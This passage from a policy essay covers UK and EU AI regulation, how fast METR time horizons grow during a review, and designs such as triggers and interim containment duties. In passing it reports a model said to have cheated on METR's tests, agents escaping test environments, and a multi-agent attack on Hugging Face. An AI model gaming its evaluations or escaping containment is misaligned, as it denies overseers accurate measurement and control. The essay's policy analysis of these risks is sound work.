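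Reynolds has a point about leverage. Narayan said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Companies could withdraw that access much more easily than they could leave the EU's market of about 450 million people. But if ministers will not legislate for fear of losing access, they also lose the threat of legislation, which might keep companies cooperative. Narayan also said in August that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, but did not explain how anyone would know when that had happened.

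In Britain, voluntary testing has become a reason not to pass a law. A government can value its testers' access so much that it won't make that access compulsory, even when there is a case for doing so.

An international agreement may not solve the problem soon either. Burnham hopes to sign the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but President Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails. SCL reports that the committee warned ministers not to let negotiations delay safeguards at home. If the next session opened in spring 2027 and the bill took 14 months, as the Crime and Policing Act did, it would become law in summer 2028.

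### From ethics guidelines to European law

In June 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements for AI systems. The guidelines were voluntary, but in June 2019 the group recommended that the Commission consider new laws in proportion to risk, and asked for a ban on scoring citizens on a mass scale.

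Most of the seven requirements eventually became duties in the AI Act. Most of these duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants or controlling a power grid.

| Requirement in 2019 | Closest duty in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Build high-risk systems so that people can monitor and stop them | December 2027 |
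| Technical robustness and safety | Make them accurate, reliable and secure | December 2027 |
| Privacy and data governance | Check the quality of training data | December 2027 |
| Transparency | Give instructions to organisations that use high-risk systems | December 2027 |
| | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Look for bias in the data and correct it | December 2027 |
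| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct | No general date |
| Accountability | Keep records and report serious incidents | December 2027 |

These duties closely resemble the guidelines, which the Act's preamble cites, though the experts did not write the duties themselves and some would probably have been in any AI law. The group also influenced the Act's bans. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had helped to draft the group's "red lines", complained in 2019 that industry had too many seats and that the phrase had disappeared from the final guidelines. The practices he had wanted to rule out included social scoring, which the Act prohibits, and lethal autonomous weapons, which fall outside the Act because it does not cover military AI.

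The next table shows how long the whole process took.

| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission appoints the expert group | June 2018 | |
| Ethics guidelines | April 2019 | 10 |
| Commission's white paper on possible laws | February 2020 | 10 |
| Commission proposes the AI Act | April 2021 | 14 |
| Parliament and member states agree on the content | December 2023 | 32 |
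| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 8 |
| Bans apply | February 2025 | 6 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 6 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 28 |

The experts took ten months to produce their guidelines, out of the 74 months between their appointment and the Act's entry into force. Negotiating the law took much longer, so the experts' review can't account for most of the wait, though the Commission might have published a white paper sooner if it had not wanted their advice first.

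### How general-purpose models entered late

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated AI according to its use. It covered a program that ranks job applicants, but had no specific rules for a language model inside that program. The expert group had not prepared the Commission for this problem, because the group wrote its guidelines before general-purpose models were commercially important.

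Member states began discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they adopted a negotiating position that included it. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and suggested that companies follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany worried that binding rules would hold back their own promising AI companies.

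The compromise a few weeks later reserved the strictest duties for models with systemic risk. A model normally falls into that class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties for new models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The 2018 expert group had little direct influence on the rules that matter most for frontier AI, but it contributed to the bill that legislators amended to include them. Legislators could add the rules this way because the bill was already before Parliament when ChatGPT made them pay attention. Without the earlier work, the Commission would have had to start a new proposal in 2023, which at the pace of the first one would have taken until 2026 to become law.

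### The duties the EU postponed

Stand-alone high-risk systems were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital rules. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that companies needed "standards, specifications and guidelines" before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The European standards bodies, whose expert committees were writing the technical details, had missed their deadline.

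EU member states gave final approval to postponing the high-risk AI obligations on 29 June 2026, five weeks before they were due to begin. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that industry and governments had doubted that companies or regulators would be ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys, a delay of a year.

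The lack of standards was a real problem. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer, called the original date practically impossible to meet. But TRT World mentions reports that American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that the US government had raised concerns. The missing standards and the political pressure may both explain the delay. Companies that dislike a rule can cite a missed technical deadline as a respectable reason to postpone it, much as gaps in the science helped opponents of acid rain controls.

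In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the omnibus from the opposite side. She thinks that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU delayed the rules without making them much better. If she is right, companies could still have the same objections in December 2027 and ask for another delay.

The postponement does not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* reports that the package gave the AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, more powers. The package also added a ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect this December. The duties that came most directly from the expert group have therefore been delayed longest, while the duties on general-purpose models,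 which were added late, are already in force.

### Why the outcomes differed

Britain's record shows that early expert advice does not reliably lead to binding law. It is harder to say why the EU's advice had a different result, because the two governments differ in size, procedure and timing, and two cases can't separate these causes. The work also addressed different questions, as the EU's experts mostly considered how organisations should use AI, while Britain's testers examined what the most powerful models could do. However, the order of events makes some explanations more plausible than others.

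A planned proposal helped, but a promise to legislate was not enough. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she became Commission president, and the Commission proposed it 21 months later. Labour promised AI legislation in July 2024 and had introduced none after 28 months. The Commission also had a reason to continue that British ministers did not have, since it wanted to prevent 27 member states from adopting conflicting rules that would split the EU's single market.

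The power to propose laws only partly explains why the EU legislated and the UK did not. The EU's experts advised the Commission, the one institution that can normally propose EU laws, whereas the Commons committee can only ask ministers to act. But AISI and its predecessor also advised a government that could introduce bills. After July 2024 that government had a large majority and could probably have passed a law faster than the EU did. The difference in procedure matters more once a bill exists, because the European Parliament and member states could add rules for general-purpose models to a Commission proposal that lacked them, while British MPs had no frontier AI bill to amend.

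Both the UK and the EU faced industry pressure. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians urged Starmer to resist American opposition to strict rules, and the campaign group behind their appeal accused AI companies of lobbying to stall regulation, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. But the industry does not always oppose legislation, and in 2026 OpenAI argued for mandatory safety requirements on frontier developers. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that rich companies can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

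A lack of public demand is the weakest explanation for Britain's lack of an AI law. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported in 2025 that nearly four in five Britons in a YouGov poll supported an AI regulator, and that 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe systems. People often support such proposals in polls without caring enough to change their vote, but it is still hard to argue that public opposition prevented a law.

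Timing probably mattered most. The EU had finished its law before Trump returned to office in January 2025, whereas Labour was still drafting its bill. After that, legislating became riskier for a British government that wanted American investment and early access to American models. The EU came under similar pressure and postponed some duties, but it did not repeal the Act. Removing the Act's duties on frontier developers would have required a majority for a new law, while British ministers could delay a decision by not introducing a bill.

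## Whether a review can keep pace with AI, and designs that limit delay

A government that intends to act on a review may still receive it too late, because companies may have replaced the AI systems the reviewers studied. METR's measurements give a rough idea of how much AI advances during a review. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time.

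Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If *D* is the doubling time, a time horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of:

2^(*t*/*D*)

A 120-day review lasts 3.94 months, so the factor is 2^(3.94/3.6), or about 2.1. The table applies the formula to reviews of different lengths. Its last column uses a slower rate that METR (2026) had estimated in January, a doubling every 196 days since 2019.

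| Length of review | Example | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 days | California's agency, 2026 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 120 days | White House task force | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | Baird's proposed first report | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 261 days | California's working group, 2024–25 | 5.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 year | An annual report | 10 times | 3.6 times |
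| 18 months | The slow set-up of a congressional commission | 32 times | 6.9 times |

The rate could change again. In January METR also estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, so progress had already sped up before the November estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when companies would already be spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

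The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make a model's time horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

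### Why task length does not measure risk

AI does not become ten times as dangerous when its time horizon grows tenfold. Thomas Kwa, who helped to develop the measure, warned in a note for METR (2026) that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Models also lag in judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam estimates that in real work at AI companies, models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

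Danger also depends on things that METR's tasks don't measure, such as whether an agent has internet access and how well its developer contains it. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a time horizon doesn't measure what a group that large can do together. The calculation therefore shows how old a review's evidence will be at publication, but not how much the risk has grown.

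### Findings that go stale and findings that last

Test results go out of date fastest. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Published results can also be revised when the model itself hasn't changed. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Reviewers who had quoted the February figures would have needed to correct them.

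Findings about the law stay accurate much longer. British testers depended on companies' consent in 2023, and in November 2026 the Commons committee found that they still did. Only Parliament can change that, so a review that reported it a year late would still have been right. Some technical findings may also stay accurate for years, such as the UN panel's conclusion that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. However, a new method could overturn that conclusion at any time.

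Reviewers should avoid basing a permanent rule on a particular test score. The surgeon general's committee could spend two years on smoking partly because cigarettes changed little between 1962 and 1964. An AI panel that works at the same speed needs to put its test results in a replaceable annex and base its legal advice on facts that will still be true when legislators vote.

### Seven ways to limit delay

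Governments and reviewers have tried at least seven designs that might keep a review from causing delay. Most of the evidence for them comes from individual cases.

| Design | What it requires | Real instance | Evidence that it limits delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Reviewers report by a set date | California's agency, 2026 | Some reviews meet their deadlines and others miss them |
| Duty to respond | The government answers each recommendation | US transport secretary's replies to accident investigators | It produces answers, but not necessarily action |
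| Draft legal text | Reviewers write the clauses of a bill | Cyberspace Solarium Commission | One well-documented success |
| Interim measure | People follow a temporary rule during the review | US pause on funding risky virus research, 2014–17 | A theoretical argument and a few cases |
| Trigger | A stated response follows a stated finding | Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Works in some cases, with disputes in others |
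| Regular updates | Reviewers revise their findings on a schedule | *International AI Safety Report* | Keeps evidence fresh; effect on laws unknown |
| Tracking body | Somebody reports on what the government has done | UK infected blood inquiry | Plausible, but largely untested |

Tama's statistics support giving a review a narrow mandate, which is not in the table. A government could reasonably start with that and add the other designs where they are easy to adopt.

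A deadline puts pressure on the reviewers but not on the government that receives their report. A deadline also needs a penalty or a fallback if it is missed. The American acid rain programme published its first assessment two years late, and opponents of controls benefited. A review may also be slow to start. McKee and colleagues describe a British inquiry into undercover policing that the government set up in July 2015 but that did not hold a public hearing until November 2020.

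A duty to respond can set a second deadline, which runs from the report's arrival. By law, the US transport secretary has 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, and must give reasons for refusing one. The risk is a hasty answer. Wilkins and Phillimore (2019), in *Royal commission recommendations*, recall that the Australian government responded within days to 76 recommendations from an inquiry into banking. The opposition had promised to carry them out before it knew what they were. However, the inquiry had published an interim report about four months earlier, which gave ministers a good idea of what to expect.

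Including draft legal text in a review saves time, but legislators still have to pass it. The Law Commission of England and Wales often attaches a draft bill to its reports, and governments have left some of these bills unused for years. Clauses written early can also commit the law to technical details that soon become outdated, so a draft AI bill should probably leave test methods to a regulator.

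Regular updates deal with this problem more directly. At METR's rate, a time horizon grows tenfold between annual reports but only about doubles between reports 120 days apart. Much shorter intervals may be impractical, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model. Each new edition can also give legislators a reason to wait for the next one.

A body that tracks recommendations makes inaction easier to see. Researchers for an Australian royal commission on child sexual abuse checked 288 recommendations from earlier inquiries and could not determine what had happened to 14% of them. The commission then asked for five annual progress reports and a further review five years later. Britain's infected blood inquiry could stay open to monitor the government because its terms of reference covered the "adequacy and timeliness" of the official response, but most inquiries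 have no such clause. Wilkins and Phillimore warn that with tracking, officials can spend their time reporting on overlapping and obsolete recommendations. A body that tracked AI advice would need to be able to drop recommendations that no longer made sense.

### Interim measures

In October 2014 the US government paused new federal funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while an advisory board considered the risks. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it had a framework for deciding which experiments to fund. Because the pause relied on the government's control of federal funding, it took effect quickly but did not bind researchers with private funding.

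The closest AI example is the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. They worked quickly, but nobody had published the conditions for lifting them.

An interim measure should last beyond the reviewers' report, for example until legislators vote on the reviewers' bill. In the simple decision model, an interim measure lost its advantage over an immediate permanent rule if it expired when the study ended and the government then ignored half of the true warnings. A company could fairly object that a temporary rule that outlasts the report might become permanent without a vote. A maximum term that only the legislature can extend would answer most of this objection.

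An interim measure may also change who wants the review to finish. Opponents of regulation gain from every extra month if there is no such measure, whereas one that burdens companies until the government decides gives them a reason to cooperate. This is plausible, but the virus researchers had the same reason and still waited more than three years.

For AI, the most useful interim measures would probably be outside checks on the environments where companies test agents, and prompt reports when an agent escapes. These measures would cost much less than a pause and would give reviewers evidence they might not otherwise get, but they would do little about dangers that the checks could not detect.

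### Triggers

A trigger is a finding or event, specified in advance, that requires a stated response. The government or company makes part of the decision before it has the evidence. An article in Transformer, published soon after the veto of SB 1047, traces the idea to METR, the UK government and the writers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, among others. Karnofsky calls these promises if-then commitments, meaning that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place. They appeal to people who disagree about AI, because someone who thinks the ability will never appear should expect the rule to impose very little burden.

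Karnofsky's best-known example is about advice on weapons. Transformer describes the threshold and the response. The measurement below is invented to illustrate what would have to come between them.

1. The threshold is a model that could replace an expert adviser on producing chemical or biological weapons.
2. To measure this, an independent laboratory recruits 200 people without training in biology and gives them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Half of them use the model with its filters off, and the others use only the internet. The laboratory decides in advance that the model meets the threshold if it raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points.
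3. If the model meets the threshold, the developer may release it only when a determined user "would reliably fail to elicit such advice". It must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

Suppose that 12 of the 100 people with only the internet succeed, and 20 of the 100 with the model. The difference is 8 points, so the developer says that the model is below the 10-point threshold. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so a regulator can reply that the true effect may be well above the threshold. The developer can release the model if the rule requires proof of danger, but has to add the protections first if it requires proof of safety. A larger trial might not settle the matter. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would still run from about 5 to 11 points.

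Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025. Its testers found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices make biological weapons, and the company released the model with stricter protections, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company acted without waiting for proof or needing a legislature to act, which is good evidence that a trigger can work quickly.

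The same case shows how easily a company can change a voluntary trigger. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of risk, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the current one. By the time it released Opus 4, it had dropped part of that promise. Anthropic said an October 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and still set thresholds for the next level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a later version as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can alter it at any time.

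A government could write the triggers itself, or require developers to write their own and obey them. Transformer preferred the second option because nobody yet knew enough about which abilities to test for, and California's SB 53 now takes roughly that approach. The worst option may be to agree on a threshold but wait to legislate until somebody crosses it. If legislating then took 24 months, as Transformer supposed, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in the meantime at METR's latest rate.

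### When people dispute the threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which Naam describes as AI doubling the pace of progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values below and above a doubling.

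Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

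More data would not resolve the whole dispute. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The choice of measure matters even more. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, far above the 1.9 times from test scores. Depending on the measure, the company could be far past a threshold that mentions only a "doubling" or not yet have reached it.

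Anthropic also had a large financial interest in the matter it was judging, since it was about to sell shares to the public. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Redactions in METR's own report keep outsiders from checking either side, which strengthens the case for an independent judge.

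A trigger therefore needs to specify the measure, the baseline, how to treat uncertainty and who decides. It also needs a default for when a test gives no reliable result. In June 2026 METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* presents this as a case of a model cheating on its tests. If an unreliable result left the trigger inactive, a developer could benefit from a model that nobody can measure. It would be safer to require the protections until somebody finds a better test.

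Some triggers can be based on events instead of a model's abilities. It is usually easier for investigators to establish whether an agent entered an outside computer system than whether a model could replace an expert. But an event trigger takes effect only after the first accident has happened and somebody has noticed it.

### Terms of reference for a six-month review

Suppose a government wants a six-month review of how developers contain AI agents. Terms of reference that used all seven designs could read as follows:

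1. The review will recommend legal duties for developers that test or use AI agents internally. It will not consider other AI risks.
2. The chair will have staff, a budget and access to classified material on the first day. By day 30 the review will publish a list of gaps in existing law.
3. The review will publish an interim report by day 90 and a final report by day 180. If the members have not agreed by then, they will publish their draft and their disagreements.
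4. From the first day, large developers will have outside engineers check each test environment before use. They will report any escape to the government within 72 hours. These duties will end when the legislature votes on the review's bill, or after 12 months unless the legislature extends them.
5. If an agent enters an outside system without permission, the developer will stop all tests in that type of environment the same day. It may resume them once an independent evaluator confirms that the repair works. If the evaluator cannot tell, the tests may not resume.
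6. The final report will include a draft bill that names the body responsible for enforcing each duty.
7. Test results will go in a separate annex. The newest will be no more than four weeks old on publication, and the government's testing institute will update them every 120 days.
8. The review will list every redaction, who asked for it and whether it affects a conclusion.
9. Within 60 days of the final report, the government will accept or reject each recommendation. It will give a timetable for those it accepts and reasons for those it rejects.
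10. The national audit office will report on progress after six months and then every year. It will count the recommendations that bind developers separately, and may retire any that are obsolete.

Tama's statistics support the narrow question in the first clause, and the Solarium Commission's example supports the draft bill. The rest of the list is plausible but less well tested. The four-week limit on test results is based on METR's growth rate, at which time horizons grow by a factor of only about 1.2 in four weeks, compared with 3.2 over the whole review.

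Clauses 4 and 5 would be the hardest to obtain, because terms of reference can instruct reviewers and commit a government but can't bind a company. Unless ministers already have suitable powers, they would need a short law or the developers' agreement. The 12-month limit might also be too short. The government would reply around day 240, leaving the legislature about four months to pass the bill, whereas Britain's Crime and Policing Act took 14 months.

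A government that wanted a review mainly to gain time could accept the deadline and even the draft bill. It would be more likely to remove the interim duties and the trigger, since those would require developers to change their practices before the report was finished.
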